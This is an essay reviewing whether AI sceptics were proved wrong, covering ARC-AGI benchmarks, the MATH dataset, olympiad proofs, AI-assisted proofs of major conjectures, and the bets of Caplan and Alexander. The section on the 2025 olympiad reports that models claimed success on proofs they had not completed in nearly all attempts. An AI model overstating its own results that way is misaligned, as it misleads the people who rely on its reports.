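OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before Astra came out. In July, its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was retained and long sessions were condensed.

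The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, takes the opposite side, but it goes too far. ARC Prize says the adapter supplies memory but no knowledge of the games. Similar settings had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores, but tripling 7.8 per cent gives only about 23 per cent, so most of the distance to 99.9 per cent must come from the model. Human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the standard harness for comparing companies, but the adapter gives a better idea of what Astra can do.

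Astra was also efficient, which matters under Chollet's definition. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. With the standard harness, the whole test cost $48,090 at medium reasoning effort but $26,098 at maximum effort, because Astra wasted fewer moves when it reasoned more.

ARC Prize observed that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules, written in a shorthand it made up, and used those rules to track the game and plan. Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic world models, an approach he has recommended for years. But Astra wrote its symbols itself, whereas programmers had written the symbolic code in Claude Code. Marcus called the result impressive, said it did not prove AGI, and said the key question was how robust the ability is.

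Chollet has again become more optimistic. Pixel Magazine, relaying an article from The Decoder, reports that he now says progress is twice as fast as he had predicted and that he expects AGI sooner than he did before.

### Whether the goalposts moved

ARC Prize has replaced its test twice, each time when models had recently beaten the old one or were close to doing so. To many people this looks like moving the goalposts. Another interpretation is that a measure of intelligence has to change as models improve, and that Chollet had said so from the start.

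The evidence mostly supports the second reading. In the 2019 paper, Chollet wrote that he planned to keep refining the dataset, and work on the second version began in 2022, well before o3. He also defines intelligence as skill at unfamiliar tasks, which gives him a reason to replace the puzzles, since a format stops being unfamiliar once developers have trained on it.

More importantly, Chollet accepted o3's result on ARC-AGI-1. He said o3 had shown an ability he had previously denied to language models, though he disputed what kind of system it was. He would have been moving the goalposts if he had announced that ARC-AGI-1 had never measured anything important.

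He also stated when the series should end. "You'll know AGI is here," he wrote in December 2024, when it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. Nobody can prove that no such tasks exist, but the time each version lasts roughly indicates how hard they are becoming to find. The original puzzles lasted five years, until o3. ARC-AGI-2 lasted at most 21 months, and ARC-AGI-3 about six months if one accepts the adapter.

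The critics have a point about how people use the first scores on a new version. ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current models, so a new version will start with low scores almost by construction, as Marcus and Davis's lists did. A low first score shows that some gap remains between people and models, but not that the gap is large or that earlier successes were shallow.

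ARC-AGI-3 also changed what the test measures. Solving a grid puzzle means inferring a rule from examples that someone else has chosen. In ARC-AGI-3's games, the player also has to explore, choose a goal and plan. ARC Prize describes these as additional abilities, so failing the games would not undermine a model's claim to have solved the grids.

The next version, ARC-AGI-4, may be harder to defend. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release it in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. The series will still measure the gap Chollet described in 2024 if ordinary people can do these tasks easily. But if only unusually inventive people can, ARC Prize will no longer be comparing AI with ordinary people, and a model's failure will no longer be evidence that it lacks something everyone has.

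## Competition mathematics and new proofs

Competition problems, like Chollet's grids, require the solver to find an approach. Mathematics problems can be much harder than the grids, ranging from school contests with one-number answers to full written proofs and problems that nobody had solved. Researchers reported that models fell short at each of these levels, and models later succeeded at all three.

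### The MATH benchmark

In March 2021, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues released 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, described in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. In one problem, Tom has one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the solver must find how many different groups of two he can choose. The answer is seven. A program marks each solution by checking only the final answer.

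The largest GPT-2 scored 6.9 per cent after extra training on mathematics exercises, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 5.2 per cent without that training. On a sample of 20 problems, a computer science student who doesn't like mathematics got 8 right and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18.

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated how large a model would need to be to score 40 per cent. Making GPT-2 fifteen times larger had raised its score from 5.4 to 6.9 per cent, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, 40 per cent is another 26 tenfold increases away:

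1.5 × 10⁹ parameters × 10²⁶ ≈ 10³⁵ parameters

"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" (2021) called it impractical to achieve strong mathematical reasoning only by making models larger, if existing trends continued. It said that "we will likely need new algorithmic advancements from the broader research community". It did not say that language models would never solve the problems.

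That August, Jacob Steinhardt, one of the paper's authors, commissioned forecasts of the best score on MATH. The forecasters predicted 12.7 per cent for 30 June 2022 and a little over 50 per cent for 2025. Steinhardt found the second figure surprisingly high. On 30 June 2022, researchers at Google reported 50.3 per cent. Steinhardt (2022) wrote, in the summary of a talk called *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, that progress had been "much faster than predicted". He also acknowledged that his own expectations had been lower than the forecasters'.

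### Whether Google used the advances they had called for

Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) describe Minerva, a Google model, in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They made it by further training PaLM, a general language model, on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. They put four solved problems in the prompt so that the model would write out a chain of thought. They had the largest version attempt each problem 64 times and took the most common answer, a method called majority voting.

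Voting helps because wrong answers tend to differ from each other. If 30 of a model's 100 attempts give the right answer and the other 70 are spread over dozens of wrong ones, the right answer wins even though the model is usually wrong.

| Size of model | PaLM | With more mathematical text | With voting as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
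| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The PaLM column supports Hendrycks and colleagues. The largest PaLM had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 and still scored under 9 per cent, so size alone had not solved the problem.

The other methods are less clearly the advances they had in mind. The largest model gained most from training on more mathematical text, which was their own idea. They had found that training on mathematics exercises raised a small GPT-2's score to about that of a model 130 times larger. They had also tried making GPT-2 write out its steps. This lowered its score from 6.9 to 5.3 per cent, probably because early mistakes derailed the rest of the solution, but they thought it might help once models wrote more reliably. Majority voting was the only method they had not discussed, and it takes a few lines of code to implement.

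The claim was right if "algorithmic advancements" includes better prompts and a vote. But Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in their conclusion that the field would need "conceptual and algorithmic breakthroughs" if trends continued, and Minerva is hard to describe that way because it was still a transformer that predicted the next token.

"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" estimated that a model would need 10³⁵ parameters to score 40 per cent, which proved to be its least accurate prediction. The estimate was based on the effect of size among models that could barely do the problems. Among models trained on more mathematical text, going from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters added almost 20 percentage points, or about 11 for each tenfold increase. At that rate, a model with roughly two trillion parameters would reach 40 per cent without taking a majority vote over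 several answers.

By January 2025 the best score was 94.8 per cent, according to the result of Barnett's (2021) forecasting question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*. Contamination may have raised later scores, since the problems and their solutions are public. The marking also ignores the working, so a model can get credit for a right answer it reached by bad reasoning.

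### Olympiad proofs in 2025

A proof tests reasoning better than a final answer does, because the marker reads every step. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs for six problems. Testing began within hours of the problems' release, so the first models tested could not have trained on the answers. Each model tried every problem four times, and markers experienced in olympiad mathematics scored each attempt out of seven.

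| Model | Average score out of 42 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 update | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 |
| o3 | 9.1 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original version | 2.0 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 |

Five other models scored between 0.9 and 2.0. Of the four best, only Gemini was available before the problems became public, so contamination may have helped the other three.

The models were good at algebra and arithmetic. They lost points by calling crucial steps "trivial", or by checking a pattern in a few small cases and asserting that it always holds. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models claimed success in all but two attempts, both by o3.

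Petrov and colleagues traced some mistakes to how developers train reasoning models. Developers teach models to put the final answer in a box so that a program can find and check it. On one problem, a model called QwQ correctly worked out that every even number satisfies the condition, but then put only the number 2 in the box.

Petrov and colleagues concluded that the language models of early 2025 were "still far from capable of rigorous olympiad-level reasoning" and that training methods at the time "may currently be insufficient".

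In July, Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of Gemini had officially reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of the six problems. OpenAI reported the same score for an unreleased model. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites Google's announcement, along with a paper whose title says that the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro was also capable of winning gold. That model had averaged 10.3 points out of 42 in the spring. This time, researchers had it check and correct its own drafts, so part of its earlier shortfall probably came from how people were using it.

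Petrov and colleagues therefore had nothing to concede, though their phrase "far from capable" was out of date four months later. Apple's paper suggesting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning" came out in June, between the two contests. The gold medals count against that broader claim more than against the report on the spring olympiad.

### Who said that models could not do original mathematics

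The answer to an unsolved problem cannot be in a model's training data, because it does not exist yet. Some mathematicians used a similar idea to test models on easier questions. According to Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?*, each took a lemma, a small theorem used to prove a larger one, from a forthcoming paper and gave it to models before putting the paper online.

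In 2025, results on open problems were still modest. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a project in which mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, an AI system that uses a language model, on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other 8. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, said that an expert might have obtained any one of the results with a few months of work.

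It is hard to find a named person who said, on a known date, that language models would never produce original mathematics. After an AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős in May 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote a parody in which sceptics insist that "AI will never touch the truly deep, creative parts of math", but he names nobody. The closest statement by named critics may be from Chomsky and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that the predictions of machine learning systems "will always be superficial and dubious". However, they were writing about language and scientific explanation, and did not predict that models would fail to prove theorems.

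The dated statements are mostly about the models of the day:

| Date | Statement | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Aaronson: "Right now", AI "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper" | In November 2026 an AI proved a conjecture that bears his name |
| August 2026 | Scientific American: the Riemann hypothesis is "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago" | An AI-assisted proof appeared in November |
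| 3 October 2026 | The mathematician Najib Idrissi: models "still need considerable supervision" | By 7 October OpenAI had released 372 papers of AI results |

Aaronson's remark, which Willison (2025) quotes, comes from an enthusiastic report that GPT-5 had helped him with a proof about quantum computing. GPT-5 made several wrong attempts first, and he compared the process to working with a graduate student. He did not say that AI would never write the whole paper.

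Fourteen months later, Aaronson (2026) announced that AI had proved the conjecture he and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009, in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*. The conjecture says that if a polynomial of degree *d* in yes-or-no variables stays between 0 and 1 and varies by a reasonable amount, at least one variable has an influence of at least 1/poly(*d*). This means the largest influence can shrink no faster than polynomially as the degree grows. It follows that a quantum computer cannot have an enormous advantage on yes-or-no questions about random data. In 2019, Aaronson had blogged about a human attempt at a proof, which turned out to be wrong. He now wrote that long-standing problems across mathematics were "dropping like flies".

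In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes his own work with models. He asks two or three other models to find what is wrong with a promising argument, then reads it critically himself. OpenAI's results don't contradict his account, because they came from an unreleased model. Idrissi also sees no good reason to let a machine prove "Lemma 3.2" but forbid it to prove "Theorem A".

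### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. This depends on where the zeta function equals zero. The zeros that matter are complex numbers whose real part lies between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that their real part is always exactly ½.

| Date in 2026 | What AI had helped to prove about the zeros |
|---|---|
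| 10 August | At least 67.2% have real part ½ (the previous record was 41.6%) |
| By 19 November | Every real part is within 3/8 of ½ |
| 20 November | Every real part is exactly ½ |

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) explains that the August result came from a failed attempt to prove the whole hypothesis, and adds that readers who knew how hard the problem was might have expected the failure. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* went further and denied that either people or AI had made any progress on the hypothesis itself. This was mathematically defensible, because showing that the hypothesis holds for some percentage of the zeros, however high, does not rule out an exception. But it was a poor guide to how soon an AI might prove the hypothesis, which depends on the system's ability.

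Aaronson was more cautious. When someone at a dinner on 19 November asked him how much longer an AI would take to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and suggested several more years, he answered that nobody should be sure of such things anymore. He woke the next morning to news of the proof, which he reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). The title is a joke about "stochastic parrots", a 2021 phrase for language models.

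Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. The proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis. Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the ones before, so nobody has to trust the model, though people still have to confirm that the code states the right theorem. According to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), the organisations responsible for Lean had confirmed this by the next day, and other mathematicians independently ran the proof on several checking programs.

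Neither contamination nor a lucky answer can explain this result. If language models only retrieve and recombine what people have written, as Kambhampati suggested, then that was enough to prove a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for over 160 years. A sceptic can more reasonably ask who had the ideas. Alpöge wrote that he discovered the proof "working with Claude", which does not show how much each contributed.

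Mathematicians had already argued about credit in September, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid motion. It was the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports rumours about where the proof came from and that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

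### Algebraic circuits and four-dimensional spheres

Three days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of another famous conjecture, made by Leslie Valiant in the 1970s. It compares two quantities that one can calculate from a square grid of numbers. For a two-by-two grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, they are:

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

The determinant is easy to compute even for large grids. Valiant conjectured that the permanent is not, in the sense that the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of *n* for an *n*-by-*n* grid. Aaronson (2026) gives the bounds in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Anthropic's proof shows that the number is at least about

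exp(c × (log n)^(4/3))

for some constant *c*. A fixed power *n*ᵏ equals exp(*k* × log *n*), and (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually overtakes *k* × log *n* for every *k*, so this is enough. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is slightly weaker but also enough. Computer scientists had long regarded the problem as a warm-up for P versus NP, the best-known open question in their field.

On 4 December OpenAI published six papers that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Sometimes one space can be stretched into another, but only by leaving a crease somewhere, so the two match continuously but not smoothly. The conjecture was that this never happens with the four-dimensional sphere. OpenAI's model found counterexamples, called "exotic" spheres. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted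 the proof for one such sphere, and one is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also make broader claims, including that infinitely many exotic spheres exist.

This result is good evidence against the view that models can only carry out long, routine arguments, because finding a counterexample requires thinking of a new mathematical object.

### Proofs that nobody has understood

Aaronson has described his change of mind most fully. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (September 2026), he recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic would be when an AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem. He writes that his current view is the same one, updated on the fact that "the wild prophecies have come true". He complains about people who respond to each new result by saying that "no one ever denied" AI could do it, and adds in brackets on their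 behalf, "I *did* deny it".

Yates, a mathematician, expects people to look back on the Riemann proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". He compares the proof to move 37 by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

Other responses accept the results but question their value. In October the Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's release of the 372 papers, writing, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, imagines G. H. Hardy saying this to Srinivasa Ramanujan, who sent him pages of strange new formulas. The association objects to how companies behave, and its objection makes sense only if the models can do the work.

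The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that what Claude produced is not a proof, because a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and has to give them insight. The length of the code gives their argument some support. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first said a written version would fill over 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000. Alpöge also said he would bet that most of it is unnecessary.

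The definition reframes the question, since the magazine that published the essay calls it "radical" and "new". But the worry behind it is older than language models. Some philosophers and mathematicians raised similar objections to the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, in which two mathematicians relied on a computer check that nobody could follow by hand. Most mathematicians came to accept the theorem but still wanted a better proof, and they can take the same view of the Riemann hypothesis. De Toffoli and Duede have a good argument that the Lean code leaves much of the mathematician's work undone, but it does not show that the model failed to establish the theorem.

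If people study the proofs and find new methods in them, that would also counter the claim that the models contribute no ideas. Aaronson already writes of "clever new ideas" in OpenAI's 372 papers, though he says people have yet to understand them.

These results do little to test whether language models have the originality to pose important problems. People posed all the famous problems that the models answered here, from Riemann in 1859 to Aaronson and Ambainis in 2009. A critic could still claim that language models will never pose a question that mathematicians then spend decades on, and unlike most claims in this area, that one would take decades to refute.

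## Three public concessions: Hofstadter, Caplan and a bet on pictures

Few prominent doubters of language models have said plainly that they were wrong. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the economist Bryan Caplan both did so in 2023, each soon after publishing a test that a model had failed. A reader of Scott Alexander's blog who posts as Vitor made a bet about pictures in 2022 and lost three years later. The three conceded different things, and had agreed to very different things beforehand.

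### Hofstadter's fried eggs

Hofstadter is best known for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, his 1979 book about minds and self-reference. In June 2022 he wrote in The Economist about nonsense questions that he and a colleague, David Bender, had put to GPT-3. The model answered them as if they made sense. It gave 18 hours and 33 minutes as the world record for walking across the English Channel, toast and fruit as what fried eggs usually eat for breakfast, and a date for the second time the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt.

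Hofstadter called GPT-3 "cluelessly clueless", meaning that it had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. He concluded that there were no concepts behind its answers, only a huge amount of absorbed text. But he didn't say that neural networks would always fall for absurd questions. He thought a system that combined language with perception and physical action might eventually recognise them, but that even this would not make it conscious.

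GPT-3 could already do better than it did in Hofstadter's examples. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a post on the forum LessWrong, showed within days that GPT-3 would reject questions like these if the prompt said that some might be nonsense. This prompt is a hint, but the model still has to work out which questions are nonsense. A careful tester would also include sensible questions that sound absurd, such as whether anyone has walked under the Channel, which people have done through the tunnel. GPT-3 most likely answered the nonsense questions by default because it was continuing a text, and in most texts an answer follows a question.

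Further training soon changed the default. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT that November, it published two models' answers to a question about Columbus arriving in the United States in 2015. The older model answered as if the date were right, while ChatGPT replied that Columbus died in 1506. Later chat models usually reply that fried eggs don't eat breakfast. When it was released, ChatGPT worked only with text, so it had neither perception nor action, the two additions Hofstadter had mentioned.

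In mid-2023 Hofstadter told the game designer Amy Jo Kim, in a podcast interview, that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had always thought that computers could match human intelligence in principle, but the goal had seemed so distant that he didn't worry about it. Now he expected AI to eclipse people soon, and he found this traumatic. He also admitted to a more technical surprise. His own theory of the self gives a central place to loops, in which a system perceives and acts on itself, and he had not expected anything like thought from a network whose signals run in only one direction. (Feeding each new token back in does give a language model a loop of a kind.)

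Hofstadter still disliked what the models wrote. That July he described in The Atlantic how someone had asked GPT-4 to explain, in his voice, why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He thought the result was empty and nothing like him, and he contrasted it with his own account of the book's origins. This is consistent with what he told Kim, because a system can advance alarmingly fast and still write bad imitations.

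Hofstadter gave up his view of how far away human-level AI was, and some of his confidence about what kind of network could think. He did not retract his report on GPT-3, which was accurate. His change of mind had little to do with the question about fried eggs. In the interview he talked about a long run of results, including chess, Go and translation. He had never named a result that would persuade him.

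### A D in January and an A in March

Caplan, who teaches at George Mason University, tested ChatGPT on a labour economics midterm he had already given his students. Another economist, Alex Tabarrok, had assured him that existing AI could beat most of them. In December 2022 Caplan guessed that ChatGPT would get a C-, his usual grade for students who repeat slogans without much comprehension. In *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*, he gave it 31 out of 100 and wrote that it did a fine job of imitating a very weak student.

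Caplan concluded that AI was "not yet" as good at economics as most students. Scott Aaronson objected that this was like calling a chess-playing horse unimpressive because it won only three games out of ten. Matthew Barnett, a researcher at the forecasting organisation Epoch AI, thought a D was amazing progress for a field whose programs could barely handle a sentence ten years earlier, and he challenged Caplan to a bet.

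Caplan published the terms that January, in *AI Bet!*:

- By 30 January 2029, he would give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which would get one attempt at each.
- He would mark the answers as if a student had written them. Barnett would win $500 if the AI got at least an A- on five of the six.
- Barnett could appeal against an unfair mark or a flawed exam to Tabarrok, or to another economist they both accepted, who could replace the exam with an earlier one.

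Caplan based his bet on the record of new technologies in general, not on anything specific to neural networks. He reckoned that at least 95 per cent of them are grossly overpromised and then underdeliver, and he saw no strong reason to treat AI as an exception. One of his readers replied that anyone who follows this rule will be right 95 per cent of the time and miss every technology that matters. The objection is fair, because a base rate is a sensible starting point but doesn't show which technologies are the exceptions.

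When GPT-4 came out that March, another reader, Collin Gray, gave it the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed. Caplan marked the answers in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. Barnett had separately given GPT-4 the same exam and marked it himself, trying to be as strict as Caplan, as he describes in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*.

| Question | ChatGPT, marked by Caplan | GPT-4, marked by Caplan | GPT-4, second run, marked by Barnett |
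|---|---|---|---|
| Blackouts and the demand for labour (10) | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| What Paul Krugman says about lost jobs (10) | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Licensing car mechanics (10) | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| What Steven Landsburg says about open borders (10) | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Credit markets and staying in education (10) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| IQ and the return to college (10) | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| Inflation and the minimum wage (20) | 6 | 17 | 8 |
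| Immigration and comparative advantage (20) | 7 | 15 | 9 |
| Total (an A starts at 60) | 31 | 73 | 66 |

GPT-4 got full marks from Caplan only on the two questions about what a particular author had written. It still made a mistake on the question about mechanics, which required seeing that licensing cuts the supply of mechanics and so raises their wages. On the credit question, it answered "false" in Gray's run and "true", the correct answer, in Barnett's. Luck and marking therefore affected the total, but both runs earned an A.

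Caplan suspected contamination, because he had posted the exam and his model answers online in January. Several knowledgeable friends told him that GPT-4's training data did not include anything so recent. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* describes his own check, using the midterm from a new public policy course for which he had no earlier exams. One question was about a pandemic policy that saves 800,000 years of life but lowers everyone's quality of life by 1 per cent for a year. GPT-4 correctly worked out that the policy does more harm than good once the population passes 80 million (800,000 / 0.01). It scored 74 out of 90 on the midterm, the highest mark in the class.

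A few readers complained about the marking. One thought Caplan had taken points off an answer about basic income only because GPT-4 did not share his politics. If so, GPT-4 still came top. Caplan also stood to lose money and a long winning streak if AI did well, so the A he gave is more convincing than one from an enthusiast would be.

### What Caplan conceded

After the first A, Caplan wrote, "Base rates have clearly failed me," and called GPT-4 a true exception to his rule. He said he would have expected a C in 2023, a B in about three years, and a mix of As and Bs by 2029. After the second exam, he compared himself to doubting Thomas, who believed only when he could touch the wounds.

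But he wrote in the same post as the first A, "I'm not conceding the bet". He thought he still had a 10 to 15 per cent chance of winning by luck, and he noted that inflation was making the eventual repayment cheaper. That chance is reasonable, given the terms. If an AI gets an A on any one exam with probability *p*, and the exams are independent, then Barnett's chance of winning is

6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶

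An AI that gets an A seven times in ten would give Barnett only a 42 per cent chance of winning the bet. Caplan's estimate implies an AI that gets an A about nine times in ten. Barnett didn't think he had won yet, since GPT-4 had got its A "not by a huge margin".

GPT-4's results also depended a good deal on who wrote the exam. That April another economist gave it nine questions from recent finals in a second-year course at the University of Rochester. *GPT-4 Fails Economics* reports a score of 4 out of 90. This didn't affect the bet, which covered only Caplan's exams, but it is a reason not to treat the A he gave GPT-4 as proof that it had mastered undergraduate economics.

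Neither man seems to have announced a settlement, and the deadline is still more than two years away. In March 2024, a year after GPT-4's A, Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024), a set of forecasting questions about his bets, said he had yet to lose one. Newer models make a win for Caplan look unlikely. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI Law School Exam Performance Plateauing* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 took eight law school exams and got seven grades in the A range and one B+. At that rate, an AI would have an 83 per cent chance of winning the bet for Barnett. That estimate is rough, because these were different exams with different markers, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. The law professors were unimpressed because o3 had done about as well a year earlier.

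Caplan kept his broader scepticism. In *Explosive Growth Bet* he bet against Barnett again, this time that the world economy won't grow by more than 30 per cent in any year before 2043. In a bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, he said he doubted AI would do "anything dramatic anytime soon". He explains in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that he expects AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. None of this contradicts his concession. Another of his readers had warned from the start that passing exams is not an economically useful job, so an A is weak evidence about growth.

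### A fox wearing lipstick

In his first post on ChatGPT, Caplan had also complained that DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, could not draw even simple panels for his next graphic novel. Alexander had the same problem with DALL-E 2 in 2022. When he asked for a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right and a green table underneath, he got pictures that matched only the general feel of the request. He guessed that a slightly better language model (the part that interprets the request) would solve most of these problems, and that a few months of research might be enough.

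Vitor disagreed. He thought that understanding such a sentence required "an actual internal world model", and that the lack of one was the main problem. He saw the same defect in language models, which he said did well only when people asked for something vague, such as a poem. "Truly solving this issue seems AI-complete to me," he wrote, meaning that it would take human-level general intelligence. He also reminded Alexander of a 2020 forecast that models like GPT would have about 100 trillion parameters by then, and he offered to bet.

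Alexander (2025), in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives the terms. On 1 June 2025, the best image model that either man could get access to would make ten pictures from each of five prompts. Alexander would win $100 if at least one of the ten was "correct in every particular" for three of the five prompts. If the two disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would judge. Because some models of the time refused to draw people, robots could take their place. (Alexander's post announcing the bet, *My Bet*, also started his exchange with Gary Marcus.)

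The prompts combine things that rarely appear together, so a model can't succeed by drawing what pictures usually show. Early models drew the more usual combinations, often putting the lipstick on the astronaut instead of the fox. In June 2022 the best of them got none of the five prompts right.

| Prompt | Imagen, September 2022 | DALL-E 3, January 2024 | Imagen 3, December 2024 | GPT-4o, June 2025 |
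|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: woman in a library, on her shoulder a raven with a key in its mouth | No | No | No | Yes |
| Oil painting: man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Digital art: child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3D render: astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick | No | No | No | Yes |
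| Pixel art: farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who marked it | Edwin Chen's team | Edwin Chen's team | Alexander | Alexander, confirmed by Gwern |

### The victory that Alexander took back

Alexander first announced that he had won in September 2022, three months into a three-year bet. He had results from Google's Imagen and thought the pictures of the cat, the llama and the basketball were right. His readers objected that they weren't quite right. Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge, offered to have his labellers judge the pictures, and they accepted only the cat. The object on the llama's tail looked more like a globe than a bell. The robot didn't look much like a farmer, the building didn't look much like a cathedral, and the ball was more orange than red.

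These objections mattered, even if they may sound petty, because the terms required every detail to be correct, and the details tested Vitor's claim that such models fall back on the typical picture. Basketballs are usually orange, so a model that draws an orange one when asked for a red one is doing what Vitor described. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait.

Chen's team was equally strict with DALL-E 3 in January 2024, which angered people who had forecast on prediction markets that Alexander would win by the end of 2023. They had put the chance at 62 per cent. In December 2024, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3* found the model's results fairly convincing but warned that Chen was "a very strict grader" who might find the ball not red enough. Alexander counted three correct prompts, enough to win. He tried to reach Chen, got no answer, and this time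 waited for the bet to end.

On 1 June 2025 GPT-4o got all five pictures right, each on the first try, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. Gwern was a little more lenient about the basketball than Chen had been, accepting it as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. This did not affect the result, because Alexander needed only three correct pictures and had four others.

The wait produced much better evidence. With ten tries per prompt, a model that draws the right scene only 7 per cent of the time has about an even chance of getting three prompts out of five, so Alexander could have won with a model that nearly always failed. By contrast, a model that was right half the time would get five successes in five tries only about once in 32 attempts.

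Alexander's forecast was less accurate than his winning suggests. The problem took years to solve, not months. In *My Bet* he also predicted that DALL-E 3 would be much bigger than its predecessor but otherwise basically the same, and would solve all these problems. It solved two of the five. Unlike the DALL-E models, GPT-4o, which settled the bet, handles both text and images in the same network. Earlier versions of ChatGPT passed a written description to DALL-E 3, which drew the picture.

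This difference does little to support the readers who had told Alexander that AI would need an entirely new paradigm "beyond LLMs" to follow such prompts exactly, because GPT-4o is a language model that its developers extended to images. It doesn't help Vitor either, since the bet's terms allowed any image model.

Vitor's general claim is harder to settle, because he wrote about "truly solving" the problem and five prompts are a small sample of it. Alexander tried a harder prompt, asking GPT-4o for a fox in lipstick with a red basketball under its arm, a raven on its shoulder, a key in the raven's mouth and a newspaper with a particular headline. The result was not quite right. Alexander compared this to a person forgetting part of a long list after hearing it once, and he expected models to overcome it by drawing one part at a time and checking the prompt as they go. He admitted that he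 couldn't prove this, and that the comparison is imperfect because the model has access to the prompt throughout.

If composing pictures from sentences were AI-complete, GPT-4o should not have done so well on the prompts Vitor had accepted as a test, because nobody thinks it had human-level general intelligence. Vitor could defend the claim by saying that only much harder pictures count, but he agreed to these prompts in 2022. In his announcement, Alexander asks Vitor for the $100 and quotes no reply. Vitor's concession came at the start, when he agreed that someone else could rule against him.

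### What they had agreed in advance

| | Hofstadter | Caplan | Vitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for later models | None | Six of his own midterms | Five prompts |
| Pass mark | None | An A on five, with one attempt each | Three correct, with ten pictures each |
| Judge | Himself | Himself, with a right of appeal | Gwern, if the two disagreed |
| Deadline | None | January 2029 | June 2025 |
| Stake | None | $500 | $100 |

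Both bets covered any kind of AI, so neither Caplan nor Vitor could reply, as Kambhampati and Chollet had, that the successful model was a different kind of system.
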